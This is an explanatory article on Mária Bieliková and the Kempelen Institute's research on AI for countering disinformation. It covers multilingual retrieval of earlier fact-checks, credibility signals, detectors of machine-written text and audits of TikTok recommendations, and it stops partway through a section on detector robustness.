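# Mária Bieliková's research and advocacy on AI against disinformation

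## Mária Bieliková, the Kempelen Institute and the European projects

Mária Bieliková is a Slovak computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence and false information online. In 2020 she founded the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT), a non-profit research institute in Bratislava, which she still runs. Teams at KInIT build software that helps journalists, fact-checkers and police find and examine dubious content. They also test from the outside what platforms such as TikTok recommend. Bieliková also takes part in public debates about AI in Slovakia and at EU level. Nearly all the research is team work, and she co-wrote some but not all of the papers.

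### From sorting information to judging it

As a student at the Slovak University of Technology in Bratislava, Bieliková moved from technical cybernetics to computer science. Her master's thesis was about diagnosing diseases in hens with expert systems, which are programs that apply specialists' rules. According to the ESET Science Award's *Mária Bieliková*, a profile that quotes her at length, she began working on information overload early in the 1990s, when the web was new, and has continued since.

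Bieliková first tried to address information overload through personalisation. Recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what a platform shows each user, record what a person reads and clicks, estimate what that person will want next and put it at the top. These estimates don't measure whether a story is true, so a system may recommend a false story about a hospital because the reader is likely to click on it. In a 2024 interview with Martin Haraj of Radio Slovakia International, Bieliková said that people have too much information and also cannot tell what is true or where it came from. Her recent work is on models that analyse the credibility of text.

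When Haraj asked how to recognise harmful information, Bieliková answered that no algorithm for it exists and doubted that one could. KInIT's teams instead look for signals, such as who created a text, what its history is and whether it uses dubious argumentation techniques, and a person then makes the judgement. This aim is more modest than the one in some of the publicity. *AI research can help us cut down on fake news*, published on the EU's research database CORDIS, presents one KInIT project as an effort to combat disinformation "through computer detection".

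Bieliková headed the Faculty of Informatics and Information Technologies at the same university for four years from 2015, according to *Mária Bieliková*, a speaker profile from ITAPA, a Slovak technology congress. She worked there until 2020, when she founded KInIT.

### Claims, narratives and a small language

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive people. Misinformation is the same kind of content spread without that intent, as when a grandmother forwards a fake cure because she believes in it. The text can be identical in both cases, so software that has only the text usually cannot tell them apart.

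A claim is a single statement that someone can check, such as "the vaccine contains a microchip". A narrative is a storyline that many separate claims support. The story that vaccination is a plot, for example, draws on the microchip claim and on claims that doctors are hiding deaths and that a billionaire planned the epidemic. People can still believe the story after one of these claims is refuted.

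Fact-checking means testing claims against evidence and publishing the result. Marián Šimko, who leads KInIT's language-processing team, divided it into steps in a workshop talk, *Horizon Europe project DisAI* (2024). Fact-checkers find a claim worth checking, look for earlier checks of it, gather evidence, reach a verdict and justify it. They can then look for other content that repeats the claim. Software can help with any of these steps without deciding what is true.

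Slovak is a low-resource language, one with little data and few tools for training language models. If someone posts "vo vakcine su cipy", which means "there are chips in the vaccine", an English-only tool that searches for "vaccine" will miss it, and so will a search for the Slovak dictionary word, *vakcína*. Slovak nouns change their endings with their role in the sentence, and *vakcína* has nine written forms. The post uses another of them, *vakcíne*, and leaves out the accents, as people often do when typing quickly.

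Some of KInIT's work deals with these obstacles. KInIT lists a project on converting Slovak words between their forms, a tool that restores missing accents, and SlovakBERT, the first public neural language model for Slovak, which it introduced with the company Gerulata Technologies.

Large multilingual models have made the vaccine example much easier, since they can read Slovak or translate it, but translation does not help with a rumour about a Slovak mayor that nobody outside the country has checked. Šimko told the workshop in November 2024 that high-quality Slovak data for different subjects and tasks was still missing. A year later, multilingual systems still performed substantially better in some languages than in others, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the final report on that project. Low-resource languages and non-Latin scripts were at particular risk. Newer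 reasoning models reduced the differences but did not remove them.

The same report gives a reason for urgency: 56% of surveyed Slovaks report belief in conspiracy theories or misinformation narratives, and only 30% trust news media most of the time. The category behind the 56% figure is very broad, and people writing a grant report have an incentive to choose a striking number. The figure supports the view that Slovakia has a problem but gives little indication of its size.

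### Who pays

A consortium of companies backed KInIT's founding, and at first companies paid for nearly everything. According to KInIT's *2025 Report*, the income category made up mainly of donations fell from 91.6% of the total in 2021 to 24.4% in 2025, while grants rose from 0.6% to 58.7% and paid work for industry from 7.8% to 16.9%. KInIT worked on 30 research grants in 2025. Eleven came from the EU's Horizon Europe and Digital Europe programmes, and another eleven from Slovakia's Recovery and Resilience Plan, which the EU also finances.

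Sixteen private companies supported the institute's basic research in 2025. The largest share came from the cybersecurity company ESET, the bank Tatra banka, the biometrics company Innovatrics, the communications agency Seesame and the software company Softec. (A summary page in the same report puts the number of donors at eleven, but the seven large and nine smaller firms it mentions add up to sixteen.) Executives from four of the donors also hold four of the seven seats on KInIT's board of trustees. ESET's chief executive is the chair, Tatra banka's chief information officer is deputy chair, and the other two are from Innovatrics and Seesame.

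ESET also runs the ESET Science Award, which Bieliková won in 2024 as outstanding scientist in Slovakia. Much of the career account above draws on her profile on the award's website. The profile is a reasonable source for what she studied and when, but its praise of her should carry less weight because ESET funds her institute.

None of the five named donors runs a large social media platform, so the donations give KInIT no obvious reason to be lenient with TikTok or YouTube. KInIT now depends more on the EU, which pays for much of the research and also regulates platforms through the Digital Services Act (DSA), which imposes duties such as risk assessment, independent audits and data access. This dependence gives an institute in KInIT's position an interest in problems that European research programmes want to solve, though it does not make the measurements wrong.

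### The projects

The dates below follow KInIT's project list, except for the end date of vera.ai. The list gives August 2025, but the project's *Dissemination and Outreach Activities Report* gives a start date of 15 September 2022, a term of 36 months and a six-week extension, which puts the end at 31 October 2025.

| Project | Dates | Funder | Purpose | KInIT's own task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central European Digital Media Observatory (CEDMO) | Oct 2021 – Mar 2024 | EU, CEF Telecom programme | Hub against disinformation for Czechia, Poland and Slovakia | AI tools that speed up fact-checking |
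| CEDMO 2.0 | May 2024 – Oct 2026 | EU, Digital Europe programme | The same hub with more partners | Support for fact-checkers and open-source investigators; assessing whether social networks follow the law |
| vera.ai | Sep 2022 – Oct 2025 | EU, Horizon Europe, with UK and Swiss money | Verification tools for media professionals | Multilingual text analysis; finding campaigns and narratives |
| VIGILANT | Nov 2022 – Oct 2025 | EU, Horizon Europe | Tools for police who investigate disinformation linked to crime | Collecting content, automated detection, part of the ethics framework |
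| RobIndAI, an extension of VIGILANT | Nov 2024 – Jun 2026 | Slovak Recovery and Resilience Plan | More robust detection of machine-written text | Methods and test data for Central European languages |
| DisAI | Dec 2022 – Nov 2025 | EU, Horizon Europe Twinning scheme | Raising KInIT's research level with help from stronger institutes | Coordination; research on matching claims |
| AI-Auditology | Aug 2024 – Jun 2026 | Slovak Recovery and Resilience Plan | Auditing the algorithms of social media | Leading the project; building simulated users and audit methods |

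According to these dates, all seven projects had ended before December 2026, CEDMO 2.0 last. The observatory has also had other funding. The European Commission's project page *Central European Digital Media Observatory Hub (CEDMO)* lists about €43 million from the EU's recovery fund for a hub under Charles University in Prague. The EU's call for proposals for the next round of such observatories closed on 3 March 2026, according to HaDEA's *European Digital Media Observatory hubs* (2025). The main KInIT project still running is lorAI, on AI for low-resource languages and other settings where data are scarce. It runs until February 2031 and is the institute's largest project so far.

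Bieliková's role in the projects varies. KInIT's pages list her as a lead and researcher on the teams for both phases of CEDMO, vera.ai and VIGILANT. Marián Šimko was principal investigator of DisAI, Ivan Srba led AI-Auditology, and the team list for RobIndAI does not include her. Of the publications listed in CORDIS's *vera.ai*, she co-wrote an audit of YouTube's recommendations and a study of language models' ability to write disinformation. She did not co-write two others by KInIT researchers, a later paper on TikTok audits and one on personalised disinformation.

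### What fact-checkers and police received

KInIT's *CEDMO is expanding the number of partners and the range of activities* describes four tools that KInIT and the Czech Technical University built in CEDMO's first phase. The first picks out social media posts that deserve a closer look. The second extracts specific claims from a text. The third alerts fact-checkers when a colleague has already dealt with the same report, and the fourth searches for articles with facts relevant to a claim. Together they cover most of the steps in Šimko's scheme, but not the verdict.

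Vera.ai delivered more, and the public can use much of it. The consortium put its results into existing products. The best known is the Verification Plugin, a free Chrome extension maintained by the news agency AFP. Newsrooms can also apply for access to Truly Media, a platform for verifying material together. The Database of Known Fakes lets users search about 190,000 claims that fact-checkers have examined. Teyssou, Porcellini and colleagues (2025) count 23 integrated components, against a target of more than ten, in their final report on the tools, *AI-enhanced Verification Tools for Professionals/DBKF final release and integration with AI platforms*.

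Fact-checkers can run the plugin's Assistant on a suspicious web page. It marks features of the text, such as persuasion techniques and subjective language, estimates whether a machine wrote it, and searches the database for earlier fact-checks of similar claims. KInIT supplied Truly Media's detector of machine-written text, which can check a whole text or an excerpt. It also shared the research on narratives with the company that runs the database, where users can now browse clusters of similar claims across languages.

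More than 160,000 people a week were using the plugin in early 2026, according to *Completing vera.ai* by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, a partner in the project. That is a large audience for research software, but the figure covers the whole toolbox, so someone who pulls still frames from a video counts the same as someone who runs a text detector. The plugin also dates from 2017, before KInIT existed. Deutsche Welle stresses that the partners never meant every result to become a product. Teyssou and colleagues report that they released new detectors in stages because of false positives, and that they had to rebuild the analysis of social networks after Twitter/X and Facebook's owner Meta cut off the data it relied on.

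There is less evidence of take-up by police. VIGILANT had 17 partners and a budget of €4 million. By October 2025 it had engaged 13 police authorities, but its community of early adopters had only two official members, according to ADAPT Centre's *VIGILANT Project Launches Disinformation Response Manual for Law Enforcement* (2025). DisAI, which was intended for researchers, produced 42 publications and MultiClaim, a large multilingual collection of fact-checks and social media posts.

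KInIT's *Monitorovacia správa* (2026), the final report to the funder, describes the method AI-Auditology produced for testing platforms. The team first described each platform's users statistically by age, sex, region, interests, and how long and how often they watch. Software then draws artificial users from those distributions. While such a user's account scrolls through TikTok, a language model compares each video with the user's interests. The account watches matching videos to the end, likes and saves them, and skips the rest. On 350 hand-labelled videos, the best model, GPT-4.1, identified the topic correctly in 95% to 98% of cases, depending on the topic, and the stance in 90% to 100%.

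The first step is the weakest because the artificial users are only as typical as the data used to design them. The team applied to TikTok for research data and, after several requests and appeals, got limited access to an environment that had neither the type nor the amount of data it needed. It instead used opinion surveys, scientific papers, companies' transparency reports and marketing statistics.

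### The Commission's expert group and advice in Slovakia

Bieliková was a member of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, set up in 2018 with around 50 members from computing, law, psychology and other fields. She told Haraj about two documents the group produced. The ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI came out in 2019, followed in 2020 by a checklist that turns them into questions developers can ask about their own systems. Neither document is binding. Bieliková counts them among the most cited of their kind, inside and outside the EU.

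VIGILANT's software helps police search for disinformation, but it could also help them watch people who have broken no law. According to its description in CORDIS, the project commits its ethics framework to the expert group's principles. The framework covers human control over automated analysis, privacy, transparency, discrimination through profiling, and the danger that people will speak less freely if they think the police are reading. Human control is also the first requirement in the guidelines, and it matches Bieliková's view that a person should make the final judgement about a text.

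ITAPA's profile lists her as a former member of the group and mentions no current advisory post with the Slovak government. KInIT itself advises public bodies. In 2025 it reviewed a method that the Council for Media Services, the Slovak media regulator, had drafted for assessing the severity of online platforms. It also ran three full-day workshops at the council on the DSA and AI regulation. With Slovakia's permanent commission on AI ethics and regulation, it organised an award for responsible AI companies.

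## Matching claims to existing fact-checks across languages

### What fact-checkers asked for

In the winter of 2021–22, researchers at KInIT, Bieliková among them, interviewed nine professional fact-checkers from five Slovak, Czech and Polish organisations about how they work and what slows them down. Hrckova, Moro and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomation, not Automation*, describe these interviews and a follow-up survey that drew 24 answers from 20 European countries. (The paper's first version had the title "Automated, not automatic".)

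In the survey, fact-checkers rated 13 problems by how often each came up, on a scale from 1 to 6, and how hard it was, from 1 to 5. The team multiplied the two medians, so a task that people did several times a day and badly needed help with would score 30. Monitoring the internet for dubious content and finding evidence, such as official statistics, were among the biggest problems. Fact-checkers did not ask for help with deciding the verdict, because they enjoy that part of the work.

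Searching existing fact-checks was a more urgent problem for fact-checkers in Eastern Europe than for those in the West, and also for those working in small languages such as Slovak, Czech and Hungarian. One likely reason is that Google's search engine for fact-checks covers larger languages better. Another is that rumours can pass through other countries first. One fact-checker told the team that Russian trolls send stories to Poland through countries such as Germany because Poles dislike Russian sources. By the time such a story reaches Poland, a German organisation may already have checked it, but a Polish colleague searching in Polish won't find that fact-check.

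Only 24 organisations answered, though they make up about 62% of the active European members of the International Fact-Checking Network. Splitting them by region leaves about a dozen in each group. The case for a search tool depends at least as much on the interviews, in which one fact-checker called looking for earlier fact-checks the most "cumbersome" task.

### From a post to a ranked list

Fact-checked claim retrieval ranks existing fact-checks by their relevance to a post. For example, a Slovak fact-checker might receive the post "vo vakcine su cipy" ("there are chips in the vaccine") after a German organisation has already checked the claim "Vaccines contain microchips".

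1. Software collects the text of the post, including any words in an attached image, which it extracts with optical character recognition. This matters because people often share screenshots.
2. A translation program may turn both the post and the fact-checked claims into English.
3. The software compares the post with every claim in the database and gives each a score.
4. It sorts the claims by score and shows the top of the list, usually ten.
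5. The fact-checker reads them and decides whether any deals with the same claim, and whether its verdict applies here.

One of two common ways to do the third step is BM25, a standard search-engine formula that scores texts by the words they share. It gives rare words more weight and corrects for the length of the text. In the example, the Slovak and German texts have no words in common, so BM25 can't match them. It can also miss matches in English, because "chips" and "microchips" count as different words, as do "vaccine" and "vaccines" unless the software trims the endings.

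The alternative is to represent each text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. If an embedding had only two numbers, a post at (3, 4) and a claim at (4, 3) would score (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96, while a claim at (4, −3) would score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and a good model puts the two sentences about chips near each other even though they share hardly any words.

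Researchers usually report success at 10 (S@10), the share of posts for which a correct fact-check appears among the first ten results. If the correct fact-checks for five posts rank 1st, 4th, 9th, 12th and 300th, S@10 is 3/5, or 0.6. Moving the 9th-ranked one to 1st would save the fact-checker some reading but leave the score unchanged.

### MultiClaim

*Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Retrieval* (Pikuliak, Srba and colleagues, 2023), which Bieliková also co-authored, introduced MultiClaim, a dataset for this task. It contains 205,751 fact-checks in 39 languages, 28,092 social media posts in 27 languages, and 31,305 pairs that link a post to a fact-check of its claim. In 4,212 of these pairs, the post and the fact-check are in different languages. Earlier datasets covered at most five languages.

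The team paired posts with fact-checks using links that professional fact-checkers had already made. Many fact-checks carry a machine-readable record called ClaimReview, which has a field for links to the posts under review. Facebook and Instagram also put warnings on posts that fact-checkers have flagged, with links to the fact-checks. Three of the researchers read 100 random pairs and could confirm 87 from the text alone. The other 13 were also correct, but their claims depended on a picture or video.

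The team then compared 15 English embedding models, five multilingual ones and BM25. These are the S@10 scores of the main contenders:

| Method | Text | Same language | Across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-T5-Large (English embedding model) | English translation | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| BM25 | English translation | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| MPNet-Base-Multilingual | Original | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| LaBSE (multilingual embedding model) | Original | 0.69 | 0.22 |
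| BM25 | Original | 0.62 | 0.06 |

In 2023, translating everything into English clearly worked best. Model size made little difference. An English model with 33 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 0.80 when the claim and fact-check were in the same language.

The gap between the two columns overstates how much harder it is to match a post to a fact-check in another language. For same-language pairs, the software searched only the fact-checks in that language, while for cross-language pairs it searched all 205,751. The cross-language pairs also mostly consist of posts in South and East Asian languages and fact-checks in English, so 0.56 is a poor guide to how often the software would find a German fact-check for a Slovak post.

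Pikuliak and colleagues restricted the first search because of same-language bias, the tendency to return fact-checks in the language of the post. They measured it as the share of the top ten results in that language when the software searches the whole collection. The share was 69% for BM25 on original texts and between 13% and 20% for the embedding models. BM25 matches words, and a Spanish post shares few with a Hindi fact-check, so it effectively searches a smaller pool, which makes its task easier. Without the restriction, BM25 on original texts would have beaten the multilingual MPNet model by 52% to 38% on same-language pairs, while remaining almost useless across languages.

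Some of this bias is useful. A claim that schools are reopening on 18 January could be about any country once it is translated into English, but the Bengali original suggests Bangladesh.

The team also fine-tuned two models by training them further on matching pairs from MultiClaim and on random pairs that did not match. On held-out posts, the multilingual MPNet model's score rose from 0.63 to 0.76 within a language and from 0.23 to 0.42 across languages. GTR-T5-Large gained only a few points. The random pairs were so easy to distinguish from the matching ones that the models soon had little left to learn from them.

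Fact-checkers may copy phrases from a post into the fact-check, which would make matching artificially easy. To test for this, the team compared posts published before the fact-check with posts published after it and found practically the same scores. GTR-T5-Large did score lower on COVID-19 posts (0.72) than on other posts (0.83). There were thousands of similar fact-checks about the pandemic, and the software often chose a different one from the one listed in the dataset, though its choice was not necessarily wrong.

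### The missing matches

The researchers checked how often the software was right when the dataset counted it as wrong. They ran six methods on the 87 posts whose pairs had proved correct, collected every fact-check that any method ranked in its top ten, and judged all 3,390 resulting pairs by hand. A pair counted as correct if at least two of three annotators agreed that it was.

They found 719 correct pairs. MultiClaim already listed 105 pairs for these posts, and the methods had found 96 of those, so the other 623 were new. Almost half of the 719 linked a post to a fact-check in neither the post's language nor English. Such pairs were missing because of how the team collected the data. A fact-checker who reviews a post links it to their own article and has little reason to add one from another country.

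With the new labels, GTR-T5-Large's S@10 on these posts, the share with at least one correct fact-check in the top ten, rose from 0.70 to 0.93. Its recall, the share of all known correct pairs that it put in the top ten, fell from 0.69 to 0.59. So a fact-checker who needs one useful earlier fact-check will usually get it, if one exists, but someone who wants all of them will miss about four in ten. They will probably miss more, because nobody has checked for matches beyond the top ten results of those six methods.

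### Newer models

By 2025, translating texts into English no longer gave better results for matching claims to fact-checks in the same language. In *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims*, Vykopal, Hyben and colleagues (2025) tested newer embedding models on MultiClaim in 20 languages. Multilingual E5 Large scored 0.84 on the original texts, compared with 0.83 for GTR-T5-Large on English translations.

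*SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a competition in which 31 teams tried to match new posts to fact-checks. Most of the organisers were from KInIT, though Bieliková was not one of them. The best average S@10 was 0.96 within a language and 0.86 across languages. In the same-language track, the third-placed team translated everything into English and the fourth used the original texts, and both scored 0.94. Two of the five leading systems that the organisers describe were trained with hard negatives, which are fact-checks that resemble the right one but don't match the post. This addresses the weakness in MultiClaim's own training.

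Scores were lower for Polish and Turkish, which were not in the training data, and the organisers concluded that unseen languages remain a big challenge. The evidence for this is mixed. The winner scored 0.93 on Polish, the same as on Portuguese and slightly better than on English. Scores are also harder to compare across languages because the number of fact-checks to search varied widely. Malay, where the winner got every post right, had 686, while English had 145,287.

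The cross-language figure of 0.86 warrants more caution. The organisers included same-language pairs so that systems could not gain an advantage by ignoring fact-checks in the post's language, and by their counts these make up 36% of the test pairs. Over two-thirds of the rest are Hindi posts with English fact-checks. Slovak and Czech had too few pairs to qualify for either track. The competition shows that retrieval has improved a lot since 2023, but it did not test the languages that KInIT's local users need most.

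Translation still helps with the related task of matching claims about science to research papers. In *Scientific Claim-Source Retrieval Revisited* (2026), translated claims gave the best results with every retrieval model tested, and using the translation alone worked better than combining it with the original.

In a second stage, large language models can read the retrieved fact-checks and drop the irrelevant ones. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models on this step in *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, which Bieliková did not co-author. Six annotators labelled 16,000 pairs of posts and fact-checked claims by hand. In half the pairs, the post and claim were in the same language, one of 20, and in the other half they were in different languages. Only 16% of the pairs were relevant, so the researchers used macro F1,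 which gives equal weight to performance on relevant and irrelevant pairs and prevents a model from scoring well by always answering "irrelevant".

The best models scored above 80 out of 100, but results were weaker for Slavic languages, Hungarian and Burmese. Differences remained after translation into English, so poor command of these languages can't be the whole explanation. The posts may have been harder, and the same-language test had only 40 per language. The researchers read 420 wrong answers, and in about 65% of them the model had treated texts on the same topic as if they made the same claim, though two posts about vaccines, for instance, can say quite different things.

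None of the seven models is newer than 2024, and much stronger ones now exist. In a follow-up, *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2025) tested six open models, four of them newer, on the same pairs. With English instructions, letting the small model Qwen3 8B reason before answering raised its same-language scores by about 5 to 11 points.

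The follow-up also found that the embedding models used in the first stage return some fact-checks too often, whatever the post is about. The entry that Multilingual E5 ranked first most often, 12 times, was a stray piece of JavaScript code. A language model can filter out such results. Adding Qwen3 8B as a filter raised the share of posts with a correct first result from 39% with E5 alone to 63%.

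Vykopal and colleagues tested filters for KInIT's retrieval tool on 1,000 posts in ten languages, including Slovak and Czech. The best filter, Mistral Large, removed 90% of the irrelevant fact-checks but also 15% of the relevant ones. The labels came from MultiClaim, so some of the fact-checks counted as irrelevant were probably good matches. Losing some relevant results may be acceptable to a fact-checker with 50 results to read, but it is a problem for one who wants to be sure that nobody has checked a claim before.

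The finished tool also summarises the fact-checks and predicts whether the post is true, although the fact-checkers had not asked for a verdict in 2022. Its model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored only 53 out of 100 on that prediction when given the retrieved fact-checks, and 30 without them. Five journalism students and one academic tried the tool and gave most features average ratings between 3.5 and 4 out of 5. No professional fact-checker took part, so it is still unknown how much time the tool saves in a newsroom.

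Text-based tools also miss claims that depend on pictures, such as the 13 in MultiClaim's sample. GTR-T5-Large scored 0.73 within a language on posts with altered photos or videos, compared with 0.82 on ordinary false posts. Better data for claims about images now exist. *M4FC* (Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych, 2025) contains 4,982 images and 6,980 claims about them in ten languages. Its tasks include spotting fake images and working out where a photograph was taken, but not retrieving an earlier fact-check. *MultiCaption* (2026) also covers visual claims in several languages.

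### From claims to narratives

Fact-checkers told Hrckova's team that they choose both narratives and single claims to work on. A narrative can persist after any one of its claims is refuted, so knowing which claims belong to the same narrative helps them.

The first step is to group fact-checks of the same claim. Software can do this by representing texts as embeddings and clustering those that lie close together. KInIT's contribution to the Database of Known Fakes in vera.ai supports browsing fact-checks in such groups. Small differences in wording still cause errors. In one example from *MultiClaimNet* (2025), a collection of datasets for testing such clusters, the software did not match two claims that the World Health Organization's head had been arrested, because one gave his name and the other his job title. *Claim2Vec* (2026), an embedding model, was tested on these datasets.

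A narrative is broader than such a cluster because it can include completely different claims. The taxonomy in *Graph-Based Detection of Disinformation Narrative Diffusion between Russian and Ukrainian Telegram Channels* (2026) places the claim that the US is using Ukraine to weaken Europe under the narrative that the West controls Ukraine for its own purposes. The researchers began with 26 narratives and 360 more specific sub-narratives, but annotators had to add six narratives and 20 sub-narratives when they read 412 recent messages. A fixed list goes out of date quickly, and software that sorts posts into it will miss new narratives.

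The alternative is to let software propose the narratives. In one common method, a language model extracts claims from each text, a clustering program groups their embeddings, and the language model writes a one-sentence label for each group. Another method links claims, people and events in a network and labels its densely connected parts. *From Repetition to Recognition* (Upravitelev, Solopova et al., 2026) compared the two methods on seven datasets. On a collection with two main topics, clustering could leave one topic with only 2% of the labels, while the network method kept the two topics balanced.

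Between 30% and 62% of the network method's labels were each based on a single claim. The annotators still recognised many of these labels as disinformation narratives, apparently because they knew the stories from elsewhere. There were only two annotators, and the researchers call the study a pilot. But a widespread narrative can appear only once in a given collection, and a tool that relies on repetition will then miss it.

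### What the search leaves out, and whose posts it uses

Retrieval can't help with a claim that nobody has checked, which is a serious limit for new local rumours. S@10 doesn't measure this, because every post in MultiClaim has at least one fact-check. A ranking program returns ten results even when none is relevant, and its similarity scores do little to show which results are relevant. Multilingual E5's top results nearly all scored between 0.8 and 1.0, whether or not they were relevant. A language model that can reject all ten is more useful here. It also helps if the fact-checker knows that an empty list doesn't make a claim true.

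The database also reflects what fact-checkers choose to work on. None of the organisations that Hrckova and colleagues interviewed had general guidelines for this choice. Staff relied on their own sense of a claim's impact on society, its timeliness and sometimes their sympathy for the topic. If they pay more attention to one party's falsehoods, the tool will find more matches for that party's posts. The remedy is more fact-checking by more organisations. Better retrieval can encourage this by saving time, but it cannot replace it.

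Collecting the data raised ethical problems because the terms of Facebook and Instagram did not allow automated collection and the users had not given consent. Pikuliak and colleagues admit that they may have violated the terms. They argue that research on disinformation is in the public interest, that it would otherwise be impossible on these platforms, and that the harm is minor. They collected only posts that anyone could see without logging in. They share the data only with researchers, leave out the posts' web addresses and remove a post if its author asks. Peng and colleagues add that the Digital Services Act now permits exploratory research on systemic risks.

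This argument is convincing as an answer to the platforms. A company should not be able to use its terms of service to block research into the falsehoods it distributes. The argument is weaker for users. The dataset keeps the full text of posts so that it won't shrink as platforms delete them, so it can also preserve a post that its author regretted and deleted. That person can ask for removal only if they know the dataset exists.

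## Judging credibility and detecting machine-written text

### Signals instead of a verdict

Bieliková doubts that an algorithm could ever recognise harmful information, and she told Haraj that people find it very hard too. She said machine learning is good at classification. It sorts things into groups, or finds the groups itself, and the patterns can help a person decide.

Software can label texts "harmful", but harm often depends on facts outside the text. A message telling a town to boil its tap water is useful during a contamination and causes needless alarm on any other day, even if the wording is identical. Bieliková's solution is to leave the judgement to a person, but if people are bad at recognising harm, as she argues, this won't guarantee a good judgement. A person can at least give reasons for the decision and change it.

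The main alternative is fake-news detection, in which software learns from articles labelled true or false and then labels new ones. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024), which Bieliková co-wrote, reviewed 175 papers and described the weaknesses of this approach. Such software loses accuracy on texts unlike its training data, copes badly with new topics and tricks, and often gives a verdict such as "false, 91%" without any reasons an editor could check.

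Credibility assessment starts from credibility signals, which are small pieces of evidence about how far to trust a text or its source. The survey sorts textual signals into nine categories, including bias, persuasion techniques, references, clickbait headlines and machine-written text. Readers can often check a signal against the text, which is harder to do with an overall verdict on credibility. They may still draw the wrong conclusion from the signal, for example by distrusting a true article because it is emotional or trusting a false one because it is calm.

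### An article and its signals

Take this invented article, which has no named author and no links:

> Doctors are hiding the truth about our tap water. A leading expert has confirmed that the town's new filters cause cancer. Anyone who loves their children will stop drinking it today.

The software extracts the text and passes it to several detectors, each of which checks for one signal. Another program combines their weighted results into a score. The numbers here are invented too.

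| Signal | What the detector reports | Warning level (0 to 1) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | An accusation presented as fact | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Persuasion techniques | An appeal to fear, an unnamed expert | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| References | None | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Machine-written text | Probably written by a person | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The weighted warning level is 0.16 + 0.27 + 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.79, so the article's credibility score is 1 − 0.79 = 0.21. A good tool would also highlight the accusation, the appeal to fear and the failure to name the expert. It could search existing fact-checks for the claim about filters.

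Suppose someone rewrites the article in a calm tone, names a doctor and links to a study that doesn't exist. The warning levels might fall to 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0.3, which gives a credibility score of 0.89. The new version is just as false as the original if the filters are harmless, and it is more likely to fool people. If the filters do cause cancer, the original's low score has discredited a frightened parent's correct warning.

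A single score therefore has many of the same problems as a verdict. Srba and colleagues treat the score as the usual final step, but they add that people can also read the signals directly, like a nutrition label. Showing the signals fits Bieliková's position better and is easier to defend, since the field has no standard scale for credibility and no agreed list of signals. One list, which experts drew up for a World Wide Web Consortium group, has more than 200 signals and is still an informal draft.

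The survey summarises a study of 28 signals by Piccolo and colleagues, which found that links, publisher and author contributed most to people's judgements. Academics and students also gave weight to fallacies and partisanship, but social media users did not find them important. The survey also includes some evidence that signals help, from Lu and colleagues, who found that accurate AI indicators made people better at detecting misinformation. This benefit depends heavily on accuracy, which KInIT's work on machine-written text shows is hard to achieve.

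### How detectors learn

To build a detector of machine-written text, researchers collect texts by people and have language models produce counterparts. They then fine-tune another language model to tell the two sets apart. For each new text, the detector returns a number between 0 and 1, and anything above a chosen threshold counts as machine-written. Raising the threshold reduces false positives (human texts wrongly flagged) but lets more machine-written texts through. Statistical detectors don't need this training and instead use the probabilities that a language model assigns to the words of a text.

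*MULTITuDE* (Macko, Moro and colleagues, 2023), which Bieliková co-authored, tested detectors of machine-written text on news articles. The dataset has 74,081 articles in 11 languages, about 8,000 written by people and the rest by eight models, including GPT-4. The best detector achieved a macro F1 of 0.85, but it flagged 26% of the human-written articles as machine-written. Three of the statistical methods labelled every article machine-written, while the commercial detector GPTZero missed 94% of the machine-written articles.

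Detectors trained only on English averaged 0.93 on English and 0.69 on the other ten languages. They averaged 0.68 on Czech, which was not in the training data. Tripling the English training text raised the Czech average to 0.73, while a similar amount of mixed English, Spanish and Russian text raised it to 0.86. The team concluded that English is a poor default for training and that even the best detector was not reliable.

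*MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopal and colleagues, 2024), which Bieliková did not co-author, turned to social media. The researchers took about 58,000 posts in 22 languages from Telegram, Twitter, Gab, Discord and WhatsApp, and had seven models paraphrase each post three times. They compared 17 detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best detector trained on these data scored 0.98, and the best one not trained on them scored 0.76.

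The detector that scored 0.98 did equally well in Slovak, although its training data contained no Slovak posts. Changing the platform reduced performance more than changing the language. Detectors trained on English and Spanish posts from Discord averaged 0.98 on Discord and 0.82 on Twitter. Those trained on Telegram posts scored 0.95 on Twitter, possibly because Telegram posts vary more in length and form.

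### Texts unlike the training data

The scores above are out of date because the test texts came from models released in 2024 or earlier. Two 2025 papers from the RobIndAI project are a better guide to how detectors perform as conditions change.

In *Increasing the Robustness of the Fine-tuned Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Macko, Moro and Srba (2025) first tested an ordinary detector trained on news and social media. It scored 0.99 on news similar to its training data but 0.55, barely better than guessing, on a mixed collection with texts from 75 generators. They then added more human texts and machine-written texts altered to evade detection to the training data. This raised the score on the mixed collection to 0.67 with the same underlying model and to 0.89 with a much larger one.

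Even the larger detector caught only 52% of the machine-written texts in that collection when the team set its threshold to allow 5% false positives. On another unfamiliar dataset it caught 83%. Achieving these rates in practice would require setting the right threshold for each collection, using texts whose authorship is already known. With one fixed threshold, the detector wrongly flagged 4% of human texts in the familiar news and 22% in the mixed collection. The 52% may also be slightly too high, because the team chose between versions of the detector using a sample of 2,000 texts from similar sources.

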